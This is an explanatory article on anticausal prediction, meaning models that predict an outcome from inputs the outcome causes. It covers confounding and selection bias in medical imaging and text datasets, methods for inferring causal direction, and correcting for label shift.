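# Anticausal prediction: learning from confounded data when the outcome causes the inputs

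## Causal and anticausal prediction, and how confounding enters

Anticausal prediction means predicting an outcome from inputs that the outcome causes. Diagnosis is a common example. Pneumonia fills part of a lung with fluid, the fluid leaves a shadow on the chest X-ray, and a radiologist or computer model infers the pneumonia from the shadow. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well neural networks that detect pneumonia generalize from one hospital system to another.

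In causal prediction the inputs cause the outcome, and in anticausal prediction the outcome causes the inputs. Predicting from a person's smoking whether they will develop heart disease is a causal task, because smoking damages the arteries and future heart disease does not affect smoking today. If X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome, a predictive model in either task estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Software fits the model the same way in both tasks, by finding a function from the X columns of a table to its Y column, even though the data in the table were generated differently.

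Prediction needs only an association, which, unlike causation, has no direction. If shadows on an X-ray predict pneumonia, then pneumonia also predicts the shadows. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines a cause as something that changes an outcome when somebody perturbs it. In its example, yellow fingertips may predict gum disease because heavy smokers tend to have both, but scrubbing the fingers would not help the gums.

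Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, named the two kinds of task and remarked that the anticausal kind may seem unnatural but turns up everywhere in machine learning. Their example is handwritten digit recognition. A person intends to write a 7, and this intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image on the paper. The label "7" is therefore the cause and the image its effect, even though the computer has to predict the label from the image.

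Text can be either a cause or an effect of the outcome being predicted. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, treat a film's genre as a cause of the words in its plot description, so predicting the genre from the description is anticausal. They treat the text of a book review as a cause of the helpfulness votes it receives, so predicting the votes from the text is causal. Other tasks are harder to classify, such as predicting a diagnosis from a scan when the doctor used both the scan and a blood test to reach it.

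### Causal graphs and the two factorisations

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) draw an arrow from one variable to another if forcing the first to take different values would change the likelihood of the second, with all else held constant. The arrows cannot form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, often a strong one, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

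The graph is Y → X when we predict pneumonia from an X-ray, and X → Y when we predict heart disease from smoking. Without further assumptions, both graphs can produce the same distributions, so data on X and Y alone cannot show which is right (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022, *From Statistical to Causal Learning*). We have to determine the direction from knowledge of how the data arose.

What the arrow adds becomes visible when one splits up the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of every combination of input and outcome. There are two ways to do it:

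P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

Both lines hold for any X and Y. For pneumonia, the upper line multiplies the probability of the disease by the distribution of X-rays among people with or without it. The lower line multiplies the probability of each X-ray by the probability of pneumonia given that X-ray. Only the upper line follows the causal direction, from disease to image. P(Y) describes the cause, and P(X|Y) describes the mechanism by which lungs and scanner turn the cause into an image. The lower line does not describe a causal process in this way, because X-rays do not cause pneumonia.

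The causal split is useful under the assumption that a cause and the mechanism acting on it carry no information about each other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen distinguish two parts of this assumption, that changing one factor does not change the other and that knowing one does not help in working out the other. They illustrate it with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitude probably differs between the two countries, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be much the same in both. With the reverse split, into temperature and then altitude given temperature, we could not expect either part to carry over from one country to the other.

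Applied to pneumonia, the assumption makes P(X|Y) the stable piece. A bad winter may triple the number of cases without changing what a case looks like on the film. P(Y|X) does move, and Bayes' rule shows why:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

P(Y | X) depends on P(Y). Suppose, with invented figures, that a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients. These rates are the same on a hospital ward and at a screening clinic because the lungs and scanner work the same way in both places. On the ward, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a shadow has the disease with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. At the clinic, where 5% have it, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30%.

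In a causal task, we expect P(Y|X) to stay the same across populations. A town may have more smokers than the place the data came from, which changes P(X), but the risk from a given amount of smoking stays the same. Ordinary predictive models estimate P(Y|X), which transfers to new populations in a causal task but shifts with the population in an anticausal task.

Schölkopf and colleagues use a simple model to show how predicting a cause Y from its effect X depends on P(Y). In the model, X is Y plus noise, and both Y and the noise are uniform, meaning that every value within a range is equally likely. If Y lies between 0 and 10 and the noise between −1 and 1, the average X for a given Y is Y, a straight line. The average Y for a given X also equals X when X lies between 1 and 9, but this line bends near the ends because Y cannot fall below 0 or rise above 10. For instance, when X is 0, the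 average Y is 0.5. If the range of Y narrows to 0–5, the average X for a given Y is still Y, but the upper bend in the other line moves from 9 to 4. A model that learned the old bend therefore learned something specific to the old population.

The assumption is a hypothesis about how the world works, and the 2012 paper presents it as one, without theorems. It implies that extra unlabeled inputs should help in anticausal tasks and do little in causal ones, and published benchmarks mostly fit that. The assumption has clear limits in medicine. Castro and colleagues describe two ways P(X|Y) can differ between hospitals. The disease may affect the anatomy differently, or the scanners and imaging protocols may differ.

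An analyst can use a graph to show which of these differences they expect. E is the site or environment a case came from. An arrow from E to Y allows hospitals to differ in how common pneumonia is. Leaving out an arrow from E to X means assuming that pneumonia looks the same on X-rays from every hospital.

### Open paths and confounders

Schölkopf and colleagues studied the simplest setting, a cause and its effect with no hidden variable acting on both. Medical data rarely fit this setting. We can explain the resulting problems using paths. A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables in a causal graph, whichever way the arrows point.

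Castro and colleagues illustrate paths with an example about sunlight. Sunlight damages skin cells, and damaged cells can lead to cancer, which gives the path sunlight → damage → cancer. Sunlight also raises vitamin D levels, which gives the path damage ← sunlight → vitamin D. Both paths are open, so the variables at their ends will generally be associated. People with high vitamin D levels will tend to have more skin damage, even though taking vitamin D pills would not damage their skin.

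Genetic predisposition can also contribute to the damage, which gives the path sunlight → damage ← predisposition. Damage is a collider on this path because two arrows meet there. A collider blocks a path, so sunlight is independent of predisposition.

Conditioning on a variable (comparing only cases that share its value, or otherwise adjusting for it) reverses each of these. Among people who have had the same amount of sun, vitamin D no longer predicts skin damage. Among people with damaged skin, sunlight and genes become associated, because somebody with damage who has hardly been outdoors probably has the predisposition.

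*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) adopts a definition in which a variable A confounds X and Y if there is an open path from A to X that does not go through Y, and an open path from A to Y that does not go through X. Many textbooks define a confounder more briefly as a common cause of X and Y. Bashir and colleagues use that version and note that it is a simplification. The difference matters for anticausal tasks because a variable can satisfy the path definition without causing the outcome.

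### Two sources of confounding

The familiar source of confounding is a common cause, which in medical imaging is very often age. Older people get Alzheimer's disease more often, and brains shrink with age whether or not a person has the disease, so age affects both the diagnosis and the scan. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* explains that a classifier trained only on brain scans and diagnoses may therefore rely on shrinkage alone, and then do worse on younger patients with the disease and older people without it.

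In a linear example, X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise, where Y and A each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6 in the training data. The disease itself raises X by 0.5 per unit of Y. Each additional unit of Y also comes with 0.6 more units of A on average, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. X therefore rises by 0.74 per unit of Y in the training data, and about a third of that rise is due to A. The rise would be 0.5 at a hospital where A and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.26 at one where their correlation is −0.6.

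So P(X|Y), the stable piece a moment ago, has stopped being stable. Written out in full, with a running over the values of the confounder, it is

P(X|Y) = Σ P(X|Y, A = a) P(A = a|Y)

The first factor is the mechanism by which disease and age together affect a scan. The second is the age distribution among sick and healthy patients. If the sick patients at a new hospital are younger, P(X|Y) changes, even though disease and ageing affect scans as before. When the graph includes a confounder, the distribution we can hope to transfer between settings is P(X|Y, A).

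The other source is selection bias, an association between A and Y that arises from how cases entered the dataset. For example, a disease might be equally common in men and women, but a hospital might scan mainly sick women and healthy men, perhaps because it runs a women's clinic for the disease and also does routine medicals for a mostly male workforce. If 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have the disease, the hospital might scan 90 sick women, 45 healthy women, 10 sick men and 450 healthy men. In its records, two-thirds of the women would have the disease, compared with about one in fifty of the men.

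| | In the population | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the disease | 100 of 1,000 | 90 of 135 |
| Men with the disease | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 460 |

Let S record whether the hospital scanned a person. Sex (A) and disease (Y) both affect S, so S is a collider on the path A → S ← Y. That path is blocked in the whole population, but the dataset includes only people with S = 1, so any analysis of it conditions on S and opens the path. Sex also affects what a chest X-ray (X) looks like. The path X ← A → S ← Y therefore connects the image to the disease, and sex meets the definition of a confounder even though it does not affect who falls ill. Chaibub Neto makes the same point about selection in general, which can produce confounding on its own and can add to the existing association where A does cause Y.

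A model trained on this hospital's data could score well just by recognising women. Epidemiologists have known the underlying problem for decades as Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes it as negative associations, among hospital patients, between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population.

Something similar to the invented hospital example happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many groups trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most of the published papers took their non-Covid images from one public database of children aged one to five at a medical centre in Guangzhou. When the Covid images came from adults, a model could separate the groups by any difference between a young child's chest and an adult's. Age does affect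 the risk of Covid, but the association between them in such a dataset comes almost entirely from the choice to combine those two collections.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models which did very well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another. Models trained on data from a single region showed the same pattern, though the researchers had expected such data to be safer. They attributed the drop to confounders specific to each source. We cannot tell from the drop alone which feature caused it, and part of it might come from other differences between the hospitals, but it is hard to see why a model that had learned to detect signs of the disease would lose so much.

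Common causes and selection produce the same kind of pattern in the data, a correlation between A and Y. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with film reviews, where the task is to predict the star rating Y from the text and the confounder A is the film's genre. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to everything than fans of horror do. Or the dataset may include only films with at least 100 reviews, a threshold that most romantic comedies reach but only excellent horror films do. Either way, genre is correlated with the rating, and a model that infers the genre from an actor's name will use it to predict the rating.

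An analyst who has measured the confounder can correct for it by regressing the scans on age and keeping the residuals, reweighting the patients until the sick and the healthy have the same age distribution, or training the model so that its predictions do not vary with age. Which of these corrections is valid, and in what form, depends on whether Y causes X or X causes Y. Veitch and colleagues derived the statistical condition that a model's predictions must meet to be unaffected by changes in the confounder. This condition differs between the two causal directions, and the two versions are generally incompatible. Enforcing the wrong one may leave the confounder's influence in place or needlessly discard information about the outcome.

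## How to tell whether the outcome causes the inputs

The causal direction of a task depends on how people made the dataset, so an analyst has to find out who measured what, in what order, and with what information. The main questions are usually what produced the recorded label, what produced the inputs, and which of the two would change if someone altered the other.

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines causation in terms of interventions. The paper writes do(x) for an outside action that sets X to the value x without directly changing anything else. X causes Y if the distribution of Y differs between do(x) and do(x′) for at least one pair of values x and x′. In one of the paper's examples, a mechanic sees only cars that will not start, and among these a broken starter is much more common when the battery is charged. But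 breaking the starter of every car would not charge any batteries, so the starter does not cause the state of the battery.

For scans and photographs, Castro and colleagues turn this into a thought experiment about editing the image before it is labelled. If the edit could have changed the label, the image causes the label. A laboratory result from the patient's tissue would stay the same however the image was edited, so the image does not cause it.

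Y here means the label recorded in the dataset, not the disease it stands for. Most hard cases are hard because the label and the disease have different causes.

### Medical labels

One example is predicting melanoma from photographs of pigmented skin. In one version of the dataset, the label comes from a pathologist's examination of biopsied tissue. In another, a dermatologist looks at the skin and labels it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant". Castro and colleagues treat the biopsy version as anticausal and the dermatologist's version as causal, although the photographs and the disease may be identical in both.

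The cancer causes both the photograph and the biopsy report. The report doesn't cause the photograph, but it can stand in for the cancer because it is rarely wrong. This works less well if the pathologist saw the photograph and used it to decide borderline cases. The dataset also leaves out lesions that looked harmless, because patients get a biopsy only if their skin already looks suspicious.

Castro and colleagues class the outlining of tumours on brain scans as a causal task, even though the tumour affects the scan. Radiologists look at scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and draw around each tumour by hand. Y is the drawing. Editing the scan would change where the radiologist draws the line, but editing the line would not change the scan. The task stays causal even if the radiologists knew the diagnosis beforehand, because that would only add an arrow from the disease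 to the outline.

A model trained on these outlines therefore learns to imitate the people who drew them, and may not find the true edge of the tumour. If radiologists at another hospital leave a wider margin, P(Y|X) changes there, even though we normally expect it to be stable in a causal task.

The causal direction is less clear when labels come from radiology reports. If the radiologist relied only on the image, the task is causal. But the radiologist may also have seen a blood test or another diagnostic result, and then editing the image would change some labels but not others. Castro and colleagues do not assign this case to either class and recommend finding out how the labels arose, which in practice means asking what information the radiologists had. If some patients also have a laboratory result that was not based on the image, the analyst can use it as the label, which makes the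 direction clear.

Prognosis differs from diagnosis because the outcome happens after the inputs are recorded. A death next year cannot affect a scan taken today, so the task is not anticausal. It is causal if the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. But editing a scan would not change how long the patient lives, unless it led the doctors to choose another treatment. The state of the tumour on the day of the scan affects both the scan and the patient's survival.

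Castro and colleagues note that researchers often treat such common-cause pairs as anticausal. How well this fits depends on how fully the scan records the tumour. If the scan captures everything about the tumour that matters, the probability of survival given the scan should carry over to other hospitals, as in a causal task. If the scan is an imperfect record, the prediction also depends on how common large tumours are among the patients, as in an anticausal task.

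A label recorded after the inputs can still reflect something that caused them. Suppose the task is to predict from a brain scan whether a patient will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease within five years. The disease usually starts shrinking the brain years before a doctor diagnoses it, so the later diagnosis is often a delayed record of a disease that had already affected the scan. This makes the task closer to diagnosis than to prognosis.

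### Text and its labels

With text, an analyst can often just ask which piece came first. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, propose this rule, on the condition that somebody produced the later piece from the earlier one. Summarisation is causal because a person reads an article and then writes the summary. Predicting a characteristic of the author from a text is anticausal. For several other tasks the direction varies from dataset to dataset, and the names of the tasks do not reveal it:

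| Task | How people made the data | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (the SQuAD dataset) | Annotators received a passage and wrote a question that it answers | Anticausal |
| Answering questions (the Natural Questions dataset) | Somebody typed a search query and annotators then supplied the answer | Causal |
| Classifying a writer's intent | The writer stated the intent and then wrote the text | Anticausal |
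| Classifying a writer's intent | Other people read the text and labelled it | Causal |
| Translating English into Spanish | A translator worked from an English original | Causal |
| Translating English into Spanish | A translator worked from a Spanish original | Anticausal |

Developers of translation systems commonly pool sentence pairs in which the source sentence was written first with pairs in which the target sentence was. Jin and colleagues recommend that anyone who collects text data record which sentence in each pair came first.

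Product reviews can be used for both causal and anticausal prediction. Predicting helpfulness votes from the text is causal, as with the book reviews mentioned earlier. Veitch and colleagues treat predicting the star rating as anticausal, reasoning that reviewers write the text to explain the score. But some reviewers may instead decide on a score by writing out the good and bad points.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how often a reviewer writes the text before choosing the star rating, and how often the rating comes first. They relied on the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people who judge an experience quickly go by its most intense moment and its end. On this account, people who judge slowly weigh everything. Lyu and colleagues scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review from 1 to 5. If the star rating was closer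 to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the text came first. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first. In a one-star restaurant review, for example, the sentences average about 2.1, but the most extreme sentence is also the last and scores 1.3. That is closer to the one-star rating, so they class the review as rating first.

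By this measure, the rating came first in 44% of reviews on Yelp, 46% on Amazon and 61% in a collection of app reviews. These figures are weak evidence, because nobody asked the reviewers which came first. The method also has to put every review in one group or the other, so it might give a nearly even split even if the measure were unrelated to the true order.

A better argument for the anticausal reading is that most reviewers have formed some opinion of the film or meal before they write the review or choose a star rating. The text and the rating both express that opinion, so the rating can serve as a proxy for it, much as a biopsy result serves as a proxy for cancer.

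The clearest anticausal cases in text are datasets whose writers knew the label before they wrote the text. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label, so the label helped to cause the hypothesis.

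Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed how much the label affected the wording of the hypothesis. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should have made the task impossible. It was right on 67% of SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label gives 34%, and on about 53% of MultiNLI. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts. They often added a word like "not" or "nobody" to write a contradiction, and a purpose or an adjective that the premise did not mention to write a neutral sentence. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the premises described photographs of dogs.

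*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers which see only the hypothesis also do well when language models write the sentences. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, which may mean that the models write in similar ways.

If the crowd workers had instead read existing pairs of sentences and judged how they were related, the task would have been causal.

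### Inputs that are causes and inputs that are effects

In these datasets, the label did not affect the premise, because the workers received the premise before they knew which label to write for. The premise did not affect the label either, only the hypothesis. Medical data are often mixed in a similar way, because one row of a table may hold possible causes of a disease, such as age and smoking history, alongside possible effects, such as a cough and a blood test result.

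von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, divide such inputs into two groups. The effects of the outcome, which they write X_E, include symptoms, scans and test results. The group X_C holds the possible causes, such as age, family history, diet and smoking. It also holds inputs like the premise, which do not influence the outcome but do influence its effects. A practical way to make the split is to ask of each input whether giving the patient the disease, or taking it away, would change the value. If it would, the input belongs in X_E, and otherwise it belongs in X_C.

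The joint distribution of all three then splits along the causal direction into three factors, namely P(X_C), P(Y|X_C) and P(X_E|Y, X_C). The probability of the outcome for one patient is proportional to the product of the last two:

P(Y|X_C, X_E) ∝ P(Y|X_C) P(X_E|Y, X_C)

Suppose 20% of smokers have a certain lung disease, and 80% of smokers with the disease have a cough, compared with 30% of smokers without it. A smoker with a cough then has the disease with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. This probability does not depend on how many people smoke, so it should be the same in a town with more smokers, provided these three rates are the same there.

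The last factor has to include X_C because smoking causes coughing even without the disease. Suppose that half the patients smoke, that 5% of non-smokers have the disease, and that 70% of non-smokers with the disease and 10% of those without it have a cough. In the pooled data, 78% of people with the disease and 19% of people without it would have a cough. Using those rates for the smoker would give a probability of disease of about 50%, which is too high because healthy smokers cough more often than the pooled 19%.

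Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows which inputs are causes of the outcome and which are effects, and that there are no hidden common causes. Some inputs belong in both groups. Being overweight raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and untreated diabetes can cause weight loss. If the weights are dated, a weight from five years before the diagnosis can go into X_C and the current weight into X_E, but an undated weight can't be assigned correctly to either. Other inputs result from the recorded diagnosis itself. An insulin prescription, for example, predicts diabetes very well in old records but is useless for a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet.

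### Diseases that share a risk factor

Risk factors cause a further problem in diagnosis. A model that estimates P(Y|X) gives the probability that a patient has each disease, but a doctor usually wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that the most probable disease may not be the one causing the symptoms, and that standard diagnostic software wrongly ranks diseases by their probability.

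In one example, an elderly smoker reports chest pain, nausea and fatigue. He probably has emphysema, a lung disease common among elderly smokers, but it is unlikely to explain these symptoms. Angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

In a simplified version with invented figures, chest pain is the only symptom. Among smokers like this one, 30% have emphysema, which in this version does not cause chest pain, and 5% have angina. Angina triggers chest pain with probability 0.6, and other causes trigger it in 10% of people. Chest pain raises the probability of angina from 5% to 25%. The probability of emphysema stays at 30%, because once we know that the patient smokes, chest pain gives no further information about emphysema. Ranking the diseases by probability therefore puts emphysema first.

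Richens and colleagues propose ranking diseases by "expected disablement", the number of the patient's symptoms that we would expect to disappear if we cured one disease and changed nothing else. To calculate it, we use the symptoms to infer what is probably going on in this patient, including which disease caused which symptom, then switch the disease off and work out which symptoms would remain. In the invented case, the probability that a cure would remove the chest pain is 0 for emphysema and 0.21 for angina, so angina ranks first. They also propose "expected sufficiency", the number of symptoms that we would expect to persist if we removed every cause except one disease. The two measures performed almost identically in their experiments.

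Both measures need more than P(Y|X). Richens and colleagues used a network of hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms, with arrows and probabilities set by doctors and epidemiologists. The network assumes that each disease a patient has may trigger a symptom independently of the others, and that one trigger is enough to produce the symptom.

They tested the rankings on 1,671 vignettes, written descriptions of imaginary patients, each with a known disease. Forty-four doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them, listing as many candidate diseases as they wished, and the software gave a list of the same length as the doctor's. The doctors' lists included the true disease 71.4% of the time on average. Ranking by probability scored 72.5%, and the causal ranking scored 77.3%, which placed it among the top quarter of the doctors. Both rankings used the same network, so the difference comes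 entirely from what they ranked by.

The gain was only 2.5 percentage points for the top-ranked disease but was larger further down the list. The causal ranking placed the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in about a quarter of the vignettes, and lower in about 2%. The improvement was greatest for rare diseases.

This is good evidence that the choice of ranking matters, but the test's design favoured the causal ranking. A doctor wrote each vignette to show how a particular disease typically presents, so the correct answer was the disease causing the symptoms. Real patients may have several diseases, some unrelated to why they came. The study came from Babylon Health, a digital health company, and did not test the method on real patients. The method also needs a disease network with the right arrows. A wrong arrow from emphysema to chest pain would bring back the original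 mistake.

### What the data alone can show

Sometimes an analyst has a dataset but no record of how it came about. X and Y may be associated because X causes Y, because Y causes X, because they have a common cause, because of selection, or because of some combination of these. With more variables, conditional independence can rule some of these out. For instance, if two variables are independent overall but associated among cases with the same value of a third, the third is probably a common effect of both. With only X and Y, there is no third variable to condition on, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out. Measuring the confounder A does not help in the linear example X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise, because each pair of variables generally stays associated given the third.

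The best-known way to infer the causal direction from the shape of the data assumes additive noise, where the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. The analyst fits one curve to predict the inputs X from the outcome Y and another to predict Y from X, then checks whether each curve's residuals (the parts it does not explain) are independent of the variable used to make the prediction. If this holds for only one curve, the analyst takes the variable used to make that curve's prediction to be the cause.

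In the earlier example, Y is uniform between 0 and 10, and X is Y plus noise between −1 and 1. Predicting X from Y leaves residuals between −1 and 1 whatever the value of Y. Predicting Y from X leaves residuals that depend on X, because Y can lie between 4 and 6 when X is 5 but only between 0 and 1 when X is 0. The method therefore correctly concludes that Y causes X.

Observational data alone can't show whether the outcome Y causes the input X when the relationship is linear and both variables are normally distributed. Suppose Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and X = 0.5Y plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.75, so that X also has variance 1. The same data fit Y = 0.5X plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.75. Both models give the same joint distribution of X and Y, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them.

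Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations, to test such methods on real data. Their additive-noise method chose the correct direction in 63% of cases (±10 points), where guessing would give 50%. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) applied a related test to 98 pairs. The test was right on about 70% of the pairs it could decide, and the pairs it could not decide tended to be strongly linear.

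More recent methods do somewhat better, though the published figures can be hard to compare. Stienstra's *One Ruler* (2026) tested several of them under the same rules, which required a decision on every pair, and found accuracies from 54.5% to 77.2%. The best method had a published score of 82.4%, but that score left out pairs on which its confidence was too low for a decision. An ordinary file-compression program, adapted to the task and with nothing to tune, reached 74.7%. The general-purpose causal discovery model in *FoundCause* (2026) chose correctly for 78 of 102 pairs, or 76.5%, ahead of eleven other methods. Its score falls to 68.4% when pairs from the same source are given less weight.

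Nearly all of these results come from versions of one collection. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) calls it the only widely accepted real-world benchmark for the problem, and notes that most simulated benchmarks build in the assumptions of particular methods. An error rate of about one in four is high when the whole adjustment depends on getting the causal direction right.

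Confounded medical data are also harder than the benchmark. Mooij and colleagues assume no confounding, selection or feedback, and the methods they compare take two columns of numbers, whereas a chest X-ray has a great many pixels. In Stienstra's simulations, the compression method was right on 89% of pairs with a direct causal link. On pairs linked only by a hidden common cause, where there is no right answer, its choices were no better than chance. But its scores tended to be much closer to zero on those pairs, which might be a warning sign of confounding.

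Text may also contain evidence of its causal direction. Jin and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe a set of translated sentences, starting either with the originals or with the translations. The originals cause the translations, so if describing the cause first is simpler, starting with the originals should take fewer bits. It did in five of their six datasets. For English originals with Spanish translations, for example, it took 2,080 kilobits to start with the originals and 2,427 to start with the translations. The exception was French originals with English translations.

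In published attempts to improve language models with extra unlabelled text, the average gain was 1.70 points across 50 anticausal cases and 0.04 across 55 causal ones. But the gains in the causal group had a standard deviation of 4.23, so the gain on a single dataset is a poor guide to whether the outcome causes the inputs. Data from several sites can be more informative, because an analyst can see which parts of the distribution change between sites.

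## Correcting for a change in how common the outcome is

Hospitals often differ in how common a disease is among the patients they scan. Under label shift, P(Y) changes between training and deployment, while P(X|Y) stays the same. In an anticausal task with no confounder, we should expect label shift if the cause and the mechanism are independent. An analyst can correct for it without retraining the model.

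### The Bayes correction

Let P stand for the training population and P′ for the new one. Bayes' rule holds in both:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

P′(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P′(Y) / P′(X)

P(X|Y) is the same in both lines, so dividing the lower line by the upper one removes it:

P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X) × P′(Y)/P(Y) × P(X)/P′(X)

The last ratio does not depend on Y. We can therefore multiply the model's probability for each outcome by P′(Y)/P(Y) and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With two outcomes, it is easier to use odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

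new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the training data)

Suppose, as in the earlier pneumonia example, that a sign appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients in the training data are sick, the model gives a patient with the sign a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. At the clinic where 5% of patients are sick, the correct probability was 0.30. To correct the model's output, we first convert 0.89 to odds of 8. The odds of disease are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, at the clinic, compared with 1 in the training data, so we multiply 8 by 0.053. This gives odds of 0.42, which is a probability of 0.30.

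The correction requires calibrated probabilities but not a model of P(X|Y), which would be hard to build for a chest X-ray. Calibrated means that about 89% of patients in the training population with a score of 0.89 have the disease. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the correction carries any such error over to the new population.

With two outcomes, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the ranking of patients does not change. A measure that depends only on the ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), therefore cannot detect that the uncorrected probabilities are wrong. But a doctor who treats every patient with an uncorrected score above 0.5 would treat everyone with the sign, and at the clinic 70% of those patients would be healthy.

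The same correction makes predictions worse in a causal task, where the expected change is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers develop heart disease. In a town where half the people smoke, 11% develop it, and in a town where a tenth smoke, 3.8% do. A smoker's risk is 20% in both towns. Applying the Bayes correction for the lower rate in the second town would wrongly lower the estimate of a smoker's risk there to 7.4%.

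Schölkopf and colleagues also caution that, in causal tasks, a fitted model may not carry over to a new population even if P(Y|X) hasn't changed, because a simple function that fits well where the training data are dense may fit badly elsewhere. For example, a model trained on light smokers may be wrong about heavy smokers.

Jin and colleagues looked for this difference between the two kinds of task in published language studies that adapted a model to a new source of text using a small labelled sample from it. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). The direction of the difference fits the theory, though gains in the causal group varied widely (standard deviation 6.57).

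### Estimating the new prevalence

The correction needs the new prevalence P′(Y), but a hospital may have thousands of recent scans and no confirmed diagnoses. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the model labels about 0.1% of patients positive, then 5% in January. The share of patients it labels positive is not the prevalence, because it misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

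If label shift holds, the model's error rates among the sick and among the healthy are the same in January as in August, because they depend only on P(X|Y). Let t be the share of sick patients whom the model flags, f the share of healthy patients whom it flags, and π the new prevalence. The share of all new patients whom it flags is then

r = tπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (r − f) / (t − f)

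We can measure t and f on labelled patients whom the model did not train on, and r on the new unlabelled patients. If t = 80%, f = 10% and the model flags 17% of new patients, the estimated prevalence is 0.07/0.70, or 10%. In the pneumonia example, suppose the model catches half the cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients. It would then flag 0.1% of patients in August, as described. In January it flags 5%, so the estimated prevalence is 9.9%, nearly twice the share it flags.

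With more than two classes, there is one such equation per class. The error rates form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to cases of each true class. Solving the equations means inverting this matrix. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true prevalence if P(X|Y) is unchanged, the training data include every class that occurs in the new population, and the matrix is invertible. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the method measures the classifier's errors and corrects for them. Epidemiologists had used the same idea since at least the 1960s.

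In the two-class case, the matrix is invertible when t and f differ, but if they are close, the estimate is nearly useless. In a sample of 1,000 new patients, the 17% flagged has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Dividing by t − f = 0.70 gives a standard error of 1.7 points on the estimated prevalence of 10%. A weak classifier with t = 55% and f = 45% would flag 46% of the same patients, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.10 gives 16 points, which is larger than the prevalence.

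The estimate is also wrong if P(X|Y) has changed, and collecting more scans does not help. Suppose the true prevalence is 5%, but an older scanner raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The model then flags 18.25% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 11.8%. A real outbreak that raised prevalence to 11.8% would produce the same flagged share. An impossible estimate can reveal the problem. For example, the formula gives a negative prevalence if the model flags only 6% of patients. But most violations do not produce an impossible estimate.

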